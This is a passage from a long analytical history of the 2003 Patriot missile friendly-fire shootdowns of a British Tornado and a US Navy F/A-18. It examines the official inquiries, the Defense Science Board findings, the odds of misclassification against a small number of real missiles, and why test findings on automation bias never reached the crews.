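The other difficulty is that the batteries agreed. If the jet is 40 kilometers from both radars and radar B transmits 0.1 milliseconds after radar A, then A shows a ghost at 55 kilometers. A's pulse reaches B before B's own echo does, so B shows a ghost at 25 kilometers. The radars would report false objects in different places, and the battalion's computer would be unlikely to match them as a single missile.

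Misclassification explains the agreement between the radars and the hit more easily than a ghost track does, because both radars would have been tracking a real jet and the missile would have struck the object it was aimed at. Riggs's sources also reported that the other F/A-18 changed on the screen from an unknown track to a ballistic missile, which sounds like an existing track being reclassified. But misclassification does not explain how software that compares speed and trajectory could classify a subsonic jet as a ballistic missile, a question Central Command did not answer. Without recordings from the battalion, the public evidence does not settle which explanation is correct. Ghosts may have caused many of the spurious tracks in Kuwait even if they did not cause this one.

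### The batteries that held fire

About 100 miles south of Echo, Alpha Battery was tracking the second F/A-18 when the jet's symbol changed to a ballistic missile's. According to Riggs's sources, Alpha had orders to launch. Its officers waited and examined the flight data instead, and the jet survived.

Alpha's decision suggests that the error could be detected from the numbers behind the symbol, at least for that jet. Echo and the tactical director may not have been able to do the same, because Alpha was farther to the rear and had more time, and the apparent missile over Karbala was heading for someone else. But Alpha's officers did make the check that the standby measure was supposed to allow.

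The next day Echo's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion command post, so it could not ask for confirmation and had the authority to fire. Its officers did not trust the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Echo's officers were right that day to treat the 15 symbols as errors, but they had no tested method for telling real missiles from false ones. A crew that ignores 15 false missiles would probably also ignore a real one among them. The battery had also lacked such a method a day earlier, on the night of White's death, when it treated a convincing symbol as a missile.

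### The reprimand and the loss of authority to fire

An Army board of inquiry later recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for failing to stop the engagement. Hawley reports that the board thought there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missiles in flight. He considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding obvious hindsight bias. In his view, the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

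Hawley has the stronger argument about the seconds after launch. The director apparently did not expect a launch. To abort it, he would have had to realize that his order had fired the missiles, and then doubt a track that two batteries had confirmed. The evidence the board had in mind is not public, so some of it may have been plain at the time.

Central Command announced no punishment. Its spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, told the Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Her statement and the board's recommendation can both be accurate if senior officers declined to follow the board. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, but the published summary gave no details. White's father said he did not hold the soldiers responsible and did not want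 them punished.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations in the theater, responded more drastically. After the second shootdown it withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. From then on, Hawley writes, a battery could engage only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved it. He gives no date for the change. If Riggs's sources were right that Echo still had authority to fire on the day after White's death, the order either came later or had not yet reached Echo, which was out of contact.

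The new rule would have protected the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down fired in self-defense without asking anyone. It might have protected White if an Air Force controller had known where his jet was and had recognized that Patriot was showing a missile at the same point. It also removed the danger of ordering launchers to ready, as long as no one gave that order before the approval arrived.

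But the rule left Patriot almost unable to do its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. According to the Army's history, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, one of Iraq's short-range missiles. Within that time, a battery would now have had to report the track, reach the controller, wait for an answer and launch. Hawley considers this impractical for most ballistic missiles and writes that the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". No American battery fired again during the invasion, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested in combat.

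## The Defense Science Board and the other official findings, 2003 to 2005

In June 2003, two months after the loss of the F/A-18, the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, Michael Wynne, asked the Defense Science Board to examine the Patriot shootdowns, according to SpaceNews, a trade newspaper. Central Command, the Army, the Army's inspector general, the US Air Force and the Royal Air Force ran their own inquiries alongside the board's. The public has seen the American inquiries mainly through summaries, press releases and a few quotations.

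The Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and wrote a classified report. Only a summary is public (Defense Science Board, 2005). It is dated January 2005 and was posted online in early March. It has three pages of text, plus lists of the task force's members and the briefings they heard.

### The task force and its briefers

Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, led the task force. Most of its eight other members were consultants or worked for defense companies. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's daily journal, the task force was to assess logistics, doctrine, training and personnel management as well as equipment. It met in closed session.

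At the task force's first meeting, in August 2003, Michael Eison of the Army office that develops Patriot gave five of the seven briefings, including those on the friendly-fire investigations and the lessons learned so far. The task force therefore got its first account of Patriot's failures from the office responsible for the weapon. Eison was also the task force's government adviser.

People with less of a stake spoke at later meetings. The members heard briefings from the Army inspector general's and Air Force investigations, the Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team and Raytheon. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research institute, spoke at three meetings. The published list of briefers includes nobody British, nobody described as a member of a Patriot crew, and nobody from the Pentagon's operational test office. The last briefings took place in April 2004, a month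 before the British published their findings.

### Success against missiles

Patriot was in Iraq to stop tactical ballistic missiles. It had "no assigned air defense role", the task force wrote, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. In principle, then, a battery had no reason to fire at any aircraft, and a friendly jet was in danger mainly if the system displayed it as a missile.

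Nine ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending, and batteries engaged all nine. The task force called eight of the engagements successes, because other sensors had observed them well enough, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The task force called Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success".

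It added some reservations about how hard the test had been, because the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had in 1991. But the Iraqi missiles had a short range, and commanders wanted to hit them high up and protect large areas in case they carried chemical warheads. The members concluded that the targets were "somewhat stressing".

### Mode 4 and the safe return corridors

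The task force counted three fratricide incidents, including the F-16's attack on the battery near Najaf. It cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It identified shortfalls in how the whole force had operated rather than explaining each incident.

The members wrote that Mode 4, the encrypted identification code, had "performed very poorly", which was "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown the same thing. They were "puzzled" that the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix". Coyle, the Pentagon's former test director, gave a possible reason in remarks quoted in the Arms Control Wonk blog post *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. He said that officials had not seen IFF as important in the way they saw "big-ticket, high-visibility programs".

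The summary gives no failure rate for Mode 4 and does not link the fault to a particular shootdown, though the British board had already linked it to the loss of the Tornado. No published finding attributes the loss of the F/A-18 to IFF, so a perfect Mode 4 might have saved two of the three airmen.

The task force recommended finding and fixing the fault in Mode 4 and adding other protection, such as safe return corridors for aircraft. A corridor does little for a jet that the computer has already classified as a missile. It could have saved the Tornado only if it had kept the jet away from the battery or if the software had checked for the corridor before classifying the track.

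### Batteries without a shared air picture

The task force also criticized how little track data the different air defense systems shared. It wrote that the links, the ability to match tracks and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchanged data, matched their tracks and used the results. A battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion, and in some cases even that was weak.

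This describes the battery that shot down the Tornado well, because its communications equipment was still in transit. It fits the F/A-18 less well, because the batteries and the command post were in contact and agreed on the wrong identification. A better network would have helped there only if it had supplied different information, such as a radar aircraft's record of where White's jet had come from.

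Some of the isolation may have been due to rules rather than missing equipment, in which case better radios alone would not have fixed it. In March 2004 Lewis briefed the task force on a "ban on data in and out of theater" and on limits that Defense Department regulations placed on matching tracks. The summary does not mention either restriction.

### Automatic protocols and trust in the software

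The task force's remaining criticism was that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were "a poor match" for the war. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The members accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but Iraq's attacks were light and many friendly aircraft were flying.

They wanted operators to have more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. They expected future wars to be harder because batteries might have to fight aircraft and missiles at the same time. Hawley reproduces two unclassified extracts from the full report that go a little further. One recommends moving toward a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, and the other recommends training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", meaning events the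 crew have not been told to expect.

Raytheon's spokesman, Guy Shields, told SpaceNews that the report confirmed Patriot had performed as designed. His claim is compatible with the task force's criticism, because its members thought the design suited a different kind of war.

Requiring a person to approve the launch would not have been enough to save the Tornado, because a person did approve it. Lewis, who had briefed the task force, made this point more generally in a paper for CNA (2018), his research institute. He listed the loss of the F/A-18 among examples of fallible human judgement and argued that human control over the final decision to fire does not prevent wrong engagements. He recommended making critical decisions earlier, during planning, so that operators have fewer to make during an engagement. For Patriot, that could mean narrowing the classification criteria or routing aircraft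 around batteries before the war starts.

His argument counts against a remedy that only adds a button for the operator to press. The task force also asked for better displays and training, but its summary does not specify what the operator should look at or how much time the operator would have to look when a missile was approaching.

The task force also had to advise on Patriot's planned successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), which American and European firms were developing together. Each MEADS battery would have three radars covering all directions and strong links to other systems. The Army planned to convert Patriot to MEADS gradually by about 2015. The task force thought MEADS could incorporate the lessons of the war, but that the conversion would be difficult. It advised keeping Patriot in good condition until each new component had been proven.

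### The arithmetic of 41,000 sorties

The task force supported its criticism of the automatic protocols by comparing the number of friendly flights with the number of real targets. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is about 4,600 friendly flights per missile, though the task force gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties, so a pilot's average risk was about 0.005 percent per flight. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

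Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks. The pilot's risk is the chance that a flight ends in a shootdown, and the crew's is the chance that the object they are about to destroy is friendly. Only the crew's risk depends on how many real missiles the enemy fires.

Suppose that the system wrongly classifies a fraction *e* of *N* friendly sorties as missiles, that it recognizes all *M* real missiles, and that crews fire at everything it classifies as a missile. The share of engagements that hit friends is then

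*Ne* / (*Ne* + *M*)

With *N* = 41,000 and *M* = 9, different error rates give these results:

| Sorties wrongly classified | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 0.1 | 1% |

A classifier that misidentifies one friendly sortie in 10,000 is 99.99 percent accurate on friendly flights, but at that rate nearly a third of the engagements in this war would have been against friendly aircraft. Reducing that share to 1 percent would have required an error rate about 22 times lower than the actual rate in the war.

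The number of real missiles matters just as much. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas and Patriot, with the same software and crews, had made the same two mistakes, only 0.2 percent of the engagements would have been against friendly aircraft. So a protocol that makes sense for a heavy missile attack can be dangerous in a war with few missiles and many friendly flights.

The task force also considered individual sightings. It wrote that with 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions". If every flight had passed every battery once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and a fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a shootdown in each would be expected to cause two or three.

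### Limits of the calculation

The figure of 2.46 million is only a rough guide, because batteries were spread across several countries and most flights cannot have passed most of them. Official sources also disagree on the number of batteries. The task force gave two figures, one of up to 40 American and 22 coalition fire units and another of 60, while the U.S. Army counted 54.

A more serious problem is that sorties, unlike coin tosses, are not independent observations. A jet with a dead transponder cannot answer any battery's identification query. Two jets flying the same route home approach the same radar at the same angle, so if the software misclassifies one, it may well misclassify the other. The jet flying with White's did appear as a ballistic missile on another battery's screen.

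The risk was therefore concentrated in some flights. As a made-up example, suppose that only one sortie in 100, or 410 flights, approached a battery on a path resembling a missile's, and that both shootdowns were among them. The risk on such a flight would have been one in 205, a hundred times the average. An exercise with a few hundred such approaches would have had a good chance of revealing the error.

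The calculation also counts wrong classifications only when they led to shootdowns. Crews saw many false missiles that they did not fire at, and the officers of Alpha Battery checked the data on White's wingman and held fire. The system must therefore have made more errors than the two that killed people, and the classification software's error rate was probably higher than one in 20,500.

Two events are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the errors were independent, standard statistical methods for small counts would put the underlying rate between one in 5,700 sorties and one in 170,000, and the share of engagements that were against friends between 2 and 52 percent. Because the errors were probably connected, even these wide ranges are too narrow.

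The figure of 18 percent also combines two kinds of mistake. American batteries engaged ten objects as ballistic missiles, one of which was friendly. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

None of this undermines the task force's main point, which depends only on there having been many friendly flights and few missiles. But one in 20,500 is not a reliable prediction of the risk in another war.

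### The Army's lessons-learned briefing

The Army's center for lessons learned had reached some of the same conclusions before the task force did. In a briefing on fratricide described by Government Executive, the center urged crews to supplement electronic identification, which had proved unreliable, with procedural methods such as designating safe areas for friendly aircraft in advance. It also recommended strict adherence to the procedures for identifying and targeting suspected enemies, standardized identification systems, better-designed voice and data links across the theater, and direct communication between ground controllers and aircraft.

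The center recommended operating the systems manually rather than on automatic. It also wrote that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", which probably means batteries cut off from battalion, like the one that shot down the Tornado.

The center found that some of the operators' skills had "atrophied". For 12 years the Army had trained tactical control officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and they had become less able to track everything else in the air. The center wanted them to follow all air tracks, friendly and enemy. This criticism was more specific than the task force's remark that operators trusted the software. A crew with no practice at following aircraft would have struggled to notice that a track shown as a missile had appeared as an aircraft a minute earlier.

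The task force reviewed a briefing by the center on the war at its last listed meeting. The task force asked for more operator involvement, a milder remedy than manual operation because it leaves room for automatic engagement when many missiles are arriving.

### Where the inquiries placed responsibility

In a September 2003 information paper, the staff of the U.S. Army's air defense school wrote that soldiers and equipment had performed admirably, but that training and interoperability problems "may have been a contributing factor" in the friendly fire. The paper also reported, as no other published finding did, that soldiers had "minimal" general knowledge of Patriot's initialization data, the settings crews load when they start the system, and of how those settings affect the air battle. If crews did not understand the settings, they would have had difficulty judging when the computer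 might be wrong.

Joint Forces Command reviewed all types of friendly fire in the war. Its lessons-learned director, Brigadier General Robert Cone, said that some incidents "could have been prevented with training", according to Stars and Stripes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better “Blue Force” Tracking* reported that the command's head, Admiral Edmund Giambastiani, told a congressional committee that there had been fewer fratricides than in 1991, but still listed their prevention among capabilities that "fell short of expectations". Patriot fratricides, however, increased from 1991, when by Hawley's account the system shot down no friendly aircraft.

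The Army's board of inquiry recommended the reprimand for the tactical director and also criticized the Army's training of its crews. Most of the public quotations from its report come from Hawley. He may have chosen passages that support his own argument about training and automation, so the balance of the full report could be different.

Central Command released its summary on the F/A-18 on 10 December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death. Its spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the commander, General John Abizaid, had asked for a review of the findings, but she did not know the outcome. According to NBC News, the command post had ordered the battery to "launch status", two missiles had launched, and the soldiers had violated procedure in how they obtained that status. This wording is closer to Hawley's account of a misunderstood order than to the Post's account of an order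 to launch, but it leaves unclear whether anyone at the command post meant to fire.

The Army issued its own statement the same day, as the news digest *10 December 2004 Military News* (2004) confirms. The statement opened with Patriot's success and said that all nine engagements had destroyed the incoming missile, omitting the task force's doubt about the ninth. It called the shootdowns "unfortunate incidents" and expressed regret, but gave no cause, blamed nobody, and referred readers to Central Command for the findings.

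The Army did list improvements that correspond to several of the faults others had named. It was adding satellite radio at battalion command posts, to connect them with the headquarters that identified targets and authorized engagements, and changing the software to improve the "identification, classification and correlation" of objects in the air. The software change suggests that the Army did not think the Tornado's transponder was the only thing that had failed. The statement does not mention automatic mode, and it describes the soldiers' training as extensive and highly realistic, which is hard to reconcile with the board of inquiry's criticism.

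| Source | What went wrong | Conduct of the soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Army lessons-learned briefing, 2003 | Unreliable IFF, poor communications, automatic operation | Some skills had atrophied |
| Army air defense school, 2003 | Training and interoperability | "Admirable" |
| Army board of inquiry, quoted by Hawley | Low standard of training | Reprimand recommended for one officer |
| British board, 2004 | Eight factors, five of them concerning Patriot | Within the rules |
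| Central Command on the Tornado, 2004 | The aircraft's transponder | No negligence |
| Central Command on the F/A-18, 2004 | Three posts mistook the jet for a missile | Procedures violated, no discipline |
| U.S. Army, December 2004 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Defense Science Board, 2005 | Mode 4, shared air picture, automatic protocols | Trained to trust the software |

Central Command described what happened in each incident, and its findings concern the transponder and the people on duty. The task force and the lessons-learned center looked for weaknesses that could cause another shootdown and found them mainly in equipment, command links and doctrine. That difference in purpose explains much of the disagreement. But the Army chose to cite Central Command's findings, which do not mention that exercises had already shown Mode 4 to be unreliable.

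### What the task force did not address in public

The task force was referring only to Mode 4 when it wrote that poor performance was "not exactly a surprise." It did not say in the summary whether earlier tests had shown Patriot classifying aircraft as missiles.

The summary also did not discuss how broad the classification criteria were, the missing Mode 1 codes, the rules of engagement, aircraft routes, or the false missile tracks in Kuwait and Jordan. It did not identify who decided that crews should use automatic mode. The classified report may cover some of these subjects. For Mode 4, the task force wrote that "we" must find and fix the problem, but named no office to do it and set no deadline.

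The report also did not say whether anyone had told the crews about the earlier exercises. It recorded that operators learned to trust the software and that Mode 4 had performed badly in training exercises, but it did not connect the two findings. Some operators may have seen these failures during exercises. Others may have heard nothing about them, and would then have had no reason to think that an aircraft that did not answer might be friendly.

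## Why the test findings did not reach crews

The Army Research Laboratory made the most direct public attempt to find out whether anyone had told the crews about the test findings. Its staff studied the shootdowns for the Army between 2004 and 2007. John Hawley, who led the work, concluded that neither operator training nor the written procedures had included information about misclassified tracks.

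### Who asked for the study and how the team worked

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, sent an email asking how to make operators vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached Hawley through his director, and the two men later went to Fort Bliss to meet Vane.

Vane was worried that operators were not vigilant, did not understand what their screens showed, and had an "absolute trust in automation". The boards of inquiry had already reconstructed both engagements, so he wanted to know instead how the air defense branch had reached the point where, as Hawley put it, such incidents were "almost inevitable".

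Hawley's team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. They briefed Vane in October. The Army manager responsible for Patriot's requirements then asked for two more reports, on design and on training. He later asked how 20 years of human-factors work on Patriot had missed these problems, so the team also reviewed the assessments and test reports dating back to the mid-1980s.

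The team had good access, but a study of one weapon after two failures cannot prove a cause, and their published reports do not compare the crews that fired with the crews that did not. Vane had also named excessive trust as the problem before they started, and Hawley had been warning about automation since 1992, so both men were likely to find what they expected. The classified inquiry reports support their findings on training. But the battery that held its fire on 2 April belonged to the same force, and its officers questioned the symbol. Crews probably had a strong tendency to trust the system too much, but that alone does not explain each shot.

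### From design choices to excessive trust

The team's causal model begins with what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation". Designers assigned the computer every task it could do and left the rest to the operators. According to Hawley, neither the designers nor the testers paid much attention to what the remaining tasks were, whether people could perform them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

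The problem was also worse because the Army did not acknowledge the system's errors and people in the branch had a "fascination with and blind faith in technology", a phrase Hawley apparently took from the classified inquiry reports. The 1991 war, the training and the inexperience of soldiers in key posts reinforced that faith. The result was automation bias, in which people accept a computer's recommendation without examining it.

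Hawley writes that the Army drifted into this position. With each upgrade, the operators controlled less and supervised more, while their training, procedures and staffing still suited the older job.

This drift may be one reason test results on misclassification caused little alarm. An operator who worked through every step of an engagement might notice that a "missile" was flying like a jet. By 2003, the same error could reach a crew that was watching the computer run the engagement. The errors could therefore have become more dangerous without becoming more frequent, and successive test reports would not have shown the change.

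### Which users knew

Hawley writes that users were not told about the classification problems, or "if they were informed, little effective responsive action was taken". If users were not told, the Army needed to send its test reports to more people, but that would not have helped if users already knew and did little.

His term "users" also covers several groups, including the offices that set the requirements for Patriot, the people who wrote the training, and the units that operated the weapon. He writes that after 1991 this community "acquiesced" in the developers' lack of urgency about classification accuracy. Some of them must have known about the problem to acquiesce in the delay. Most likely, staff offices knew at least in general terms that Patriot misclassified tracks, and most soldiers in the control vans did not know.

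Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former test director, gave a similarly ambiguous answer when CBS News asked him whether "the people who ran the Patriot system" would have known about the problem of misidentifying planes. "They certainly should have been. I believe they were," he said. The phrase could mean program managers, commanders or crews, and Coyle was stating his belief rather than describing a document he had seen them receive.

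### Five routes from a test report to a crew

A finding that Patriot misclassified aircraft could have changed what happened in the van in several ways:

| Route | Who controlled it | What happened on it |
|---|---|---|
| Software upgrades | The program office and its contractor | Upgrades did not fully correct the errors |
| Operator training | The air defense school and the units | Hawley found that the information did not enter it |
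| Written procedures | The school and the units | Hawley found that the information did not enter them |
| Orders in the theater | Battalions and higher commands | No published account mentions an order before the Tornado's loss |
| Fielding approval | The program office and an independent Army evaluator | In 2006 the evaluator could follow up equipment faults but not training faults |

Patriot's developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and equipment that could recognize an aircraft without a coded reply. Such a solution would have been better than any warning because it would have removed the error before the crew saw it. But developers who expect to fix a fault in the next version have less reason to write a warning about it in the meantime.

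Redesigning the system after testing was also difficult. In his 2017 history, Hawley describes the Pentagon's way of buying weapons as an "irreversible waterfall", in which information moves only forward, from requirements to design, testing and use. The main tests come just before a formal decision on whether to proceed, when there is rarely time or money to reconsider the design, so the quickest remedy for a fault found in testing is usually to tell the weapon's future operators about it.

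The way the Army designed its training may have kept the test finding from crews. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, cite the Defense Science Board's complaint that the Army rarely analyzed a job properly before designing the training for it. They warn against updating an old task list when the Army uses a weapon for a new purpose, and give Patriot's use against ballistic missiles as an example. A task list from the early 1980s would not have told operators to check whether an apparent ballistic missile was really a jet, because Patriot did not yet engage ballistic missiles. An instructor working from an updated version of that list might have had no lesson where the test finding belonged.

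Hawley's statement covers both the Army-wide tactics, techniques and procedures and the standing procedures of individual units. He quotes none of these documents, so the statement rests on his team's review. Without the test findings, crews could override the computer but had no guidance on when it was likely to be wrong.

Orders were the fastest way to get the findings to crews. McCarthy points out that the battalion could have told the battery that shot down the Tornado to narrow its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Without a data link, the battalion could still have passed the instruction by voice through the neighboring battery, and the crew could have typed the new values into the van's displays. McCarthy also faults the higher headquarters for having no policy that restricted the criteria to the expected threats. He gives no evidence that anyone had considered an order to narrow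 the criteria before the shootdown.

Commanders acted quickly once they believed there was a danger. After the loss of the Tornado, they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, and the order was in force within ten days. They did this without a new manual, software release or training course. Before 23 March, they had lacked either the information or the belief that it mattered.

Before the Army issues a new version of a weapon, it decides whether the weapon is fit for release. If testing has found faults in the equipment, the program manager must write a "get well" plan, and the independent evaluator checks that the manager carries it out. During a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team saw that there was no equivalent process for faults in training. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from the Army's training command or from the command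 that trained the units. It could inform them, but they did not have to reply. Hawley thought that only the operations staff at Army headquarters could order the two commands to act.

This evidence is from 2006, and Hawley does not say whether the same arrangement applied to the tests before the war. But he presents the difference as routine practice, which suggests that it was not new.

### Test problems that became training issues

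When Hawley's team reviewed the old assessments and test reports, they found that many of the human performance problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests, but nobody had raised an alarm. According to Hawley, people most often played down such problems by calling them isolated training issues that schools or units could fix later. Most of the problems labeled this way were never addressed.

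If the rules for fielding were the same in the 1990s, the way testers classified a problem determined who had to respond to it. Suppose a test crew approved an engagement against a friendly aircraft that the computer had misidentified as a missile. If the testers recorded a software fault, the program manager had to provide a written plan, but if they recorded that the crew needed more training, the matter passed to commands that did not have to answer. The program could then proceed, and everyone involved could truthfully say that they had reported the problem.

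The crew and the computer both made mistakes in the same event, but the label "training issue" covered only the crew's mistake. The label was not dishonest, since better training would probably have helped.

The Army's human-factors specialists also missed this, and Hawley includes himself in that criticism. Their early assessments dealt mostly with controls, displays and symbols. They relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews, and continued to do so as the operator's job changed. Asking operators does little to reveal an unknown weakness, because they "don't know what they don't know". A crew that believes the computer never mistakes a jet for a missile will not mention the possibility in a questionnaire.

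The specialists also had examples from outside the Army. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacker. Human factors researchers had written widely about that case and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, but Hawley's team found no mention of either in the Patriot documents.

### The assumption that operators would compensate

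The Army assumed, without testing, that operators would make up for the weakness in classification. Hawley and colleagues, in their 2006 report, call the contradiction in this assumption the "Catch-22" of automated systems. An organization automates a task because it thinks the computer will do it better than people, but then expects people to notice when the computer has done it badly.

The contradiction was sharp in Patriot's case, because the radar and computer measured speed and altitude far better than a soldier could. To catch an error, the operator had to check the data behind the displayed symbol or have information that the computer lacked.

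By testing the assumption, the Army could also have measured how much a warning helped crews. If evaluators had marked ten friendly aircraft with a missile's symbol and unwarned crews had caught two of the errors, the Army could have estimated that unwarned crews caught about a fifth of such errors. It could then have repeated the trial with warned crews and compared the results.

In 2006 Hawley's team saw one reason why tests might not show how crews dealt with the computer's errors. When the test crews were not ready for an event, the planners often rewrote or restricted it to suit them. This kept the test moving but removed the surprises that would have revealed how crews handled those errors. Hawley had seen the same thing in other tests, but he does not say that it happened in Patriot's tests before 2003.

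### Training by drill

The Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot's "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to Hawley, the branch taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up, move and set up the battery. Repetition is a good way to learn those jobs because their steps have a fixed order, but in an air battle the right step depends on what the track turns out to be.

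The standards reinforced the drills, because the Army judged crews and units mainly on how well they carried out the routines. A crew could perform each task correctly and still be what Hawley and colleagues call "clueless" about fighting the air battle. Crews and their commanders came to believe, because of good scores, that the crews were ready for combat.

A warning about misclassification would have conflicted with this training. Ballistic missile drills teach soldiers to respond to the symbol by carrying out the steps quickly, but the warning would have given them reason to doubt the symbol itself. If instructors had kept grading speed, crews would probably have learned the warning for a written exam and ignored it at the console.

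In their first report, in 2005, Hawley and colleagues cite research recommending that operators of an automated system learn how reliable it is, what causes its errors, and which situations make errors more likely. For Patriot, this would have meant telling crews roughly how often the system misclassified aircraft, how its criteria worked, and that misclassification was more likely when a friendly jet descended toward the battery. The Army had already seen misclassification in its tests, so the researchers' caution that no simulator can rehearse an unknown fault does not excuse leaving this out of training.

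But one lesson on the subject would not have been enough. In 2006 Hawley and colleagues warned the Army against simply adding the anomalies of 2003 to its training scenarios, because the next war would produce different ones, and they wanted crews who could recognize an unfamiliar error. They cited estimates that a person needs between 5,000 and 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert in a complex activity. A soldier who spent ten hours a week at a console would need almost ten years to reach the lower figure, and Patriot operators changed posts long before that.

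### Why nobody carried the findings further

Several explanations are available, and more than one may be true.

The simplest explanation is that the test results stayed with the developers. Hawley's hedged wording allows for this, and the one-way acquisition process makes it plausible. But it is probably incomplete, because training developers as well as system developers set aside his more general warnings about automatic mode in 1992.

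The second possibility, that users had the findings and discounted them, has better support. The strongest evidence comes from after the war. By 2006 everyone concerned with Patriot knew about the shootdowns, but Hawley found that the request to release the new software still mostly ignored the human performance problems its test had revealed. If people could overlook such problems after three deaths, they could also have overlooked them before the war, when the deaths had occurred only in simulation. This inference relies on later behavior, though, and some of the people involved were different by then.

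Coyle told CBS News that the focus was on hitting targets, and that friendly fire did not get the same money or priority. Joseph Cirincione thought that all weapons programs tend to play up good news until the weapon has passed its evaluations and to fix the problems afterwards. "You don't get promoted for reporting bad news," he said. Neither man described a particular report that someone had buried. Their accounts fit the emphasis on hits and misses in the published PAC-3 results, and explain how a finding could reach the right offices and have no effect.

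Secrecy explains less, because an army can keep a weakness from the public and still tell the soldiers who operate the weapon. Patriot crews already handled encrypted IFF codes. The Army also cleared Hawley's 1994 report on people and automated air defense for unlimited public release, so it did not object to general warnings about automation. Secrecy could have kept crews from learning the details they needed most, such as the flight paths that confused the computer, if the Army had classified them too highly for instructors to use in an ordinary lesson.

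Divided responsibility explains the neglect of IFF well, because the exchange involved an Army interrogator and a transponder in an aircraft from another service or country, but it is a poor explanation for misclassification, because the Army was responsible for the software, the training and the crews.

In his 2017 history, Hawley takes a more pessimistic view, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen in some systems because their parts interact in unexpected ways. Hawley argues that mistakes like those of 2003 will always be possible because automated weapons are not reliable enough to work alone and people are poor at stepping in when the weapons fail.

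This explains why an accident of some kind was likely, but not why crews were not warned about an error that tests had already found. Hawley himself says that specialists can predict the kinds of errors an automated system will cause, though not when or how often they will happen. He also says that some organizations, such as air traffic control centers and nuclear submarines, run complex systems with very few failures, and that Patriot units were not among them. The Army could have lowered the risk, even if it could not have eliminated it.

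### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Most of the deciding evidence would be in ordinary administrative documents from the years before the war:

| Explanation | Where to look | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Results stayed with developers | Distribution lists of the operational test reports | The air defense school and the units are missing from them |
| Users discounted the results | The school's replies to those reports, and its lesson plans | The school received the finding and chose not to change the course |
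| Programs rewarded intercepts | Pass criteria and program reviews | Targets for hits, but no limit on simulated fratricides |
| Secrecy | Classification markings and the clearances of crews and instructors | Markings that kept the finding out of lessons |
| No service owned the IFF problem | Budget requests for Mode 4 repairs | Each service left the repair to another |
| Such accidents are unavoidable | Trials with warned and unwarned crews | Both groups make the error about equally often |

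The classified board of inquiry reports might settle part of this more quickly if investigators asked the crews what they had known. Hawley read documents from those inquiries and still wrote that users were either not informed or did little. Either the investigators did not ask, the answers differed, or he could not repeat them in an unclassified report.

### The case that there was no time for warnings

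A sceptic could argue that getting the test findings to crews would have made no difference. By Hawley's figure, the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. He and his colleagues also cite a finding that the more reliable an automated system is, the worse people do when it fails. Knowing that the system is sometimes wrong does not help a crew with ten seconds to decide, because it does not tell them whether the system is wrong now.

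A warning could also do harm. Suppose warned crews had held fire on half of the friendly aircraft and, by mistake, on one in ten real missiles. With the two friendly aircraft and nine missiles of 2003, they would have spared one aircraft and let about one missile through. Research in the 2005 report indicates that operators are slow to regain trust in a system after seeing it fail, so some crews might have gone from trusting the system completely to not trusting it at all.

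This is a strong argument against relying on crews to remember a general caution during an engagement. It is much weaker against making decisions during planning, as Larry Lewis recommended, because these take none of the crew's time during an engagement. Practice can also make a check fast enough to use, at least if a crew has the minute that the British board estimated.

### Whether a warning would have saved the Tornado

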